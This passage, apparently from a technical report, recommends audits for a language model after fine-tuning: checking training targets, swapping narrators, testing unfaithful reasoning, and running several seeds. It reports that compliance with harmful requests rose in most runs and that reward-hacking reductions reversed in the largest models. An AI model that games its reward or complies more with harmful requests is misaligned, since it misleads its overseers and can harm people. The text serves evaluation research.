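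The targets need a separate audit, because they can differ from the answers the model usually gives. Developers can compare the rate of bad verdicts in the targets with the rate in the model's usual answers. If they choose each target from several candidates, they can also check whether higher-scoring candidates contain more errors.

After training, developers should repeat the original tests and add these:

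1. Count the pairs in all four categories of the first table above, since a flip rate combines two of them and hides the other two.
2. Swap who tells the story, and check whether the model now sides with both narrators more often.
3. Among verdicts that a distractor still changes, count how often the written reasoning mentions it.
4. Test general knowledge and responses to harmful requests. In the experiments by Africa and Mani, scores for compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.
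5. Compare the model with a control trained only on clean prompts, as Imran and colleagues did.
6. Audit the model at the size that users will get, because the effect on reward hacking reversed in the largest models.

Developers should also repeat the training with several random seeds if they can. Among the five methods that generate answers, the largest average reduction in reward hacking was 27.7 points, but the standard deviation between runs for that method was 28.6 points, so a good result from one run is weak evidence that the next will be good.
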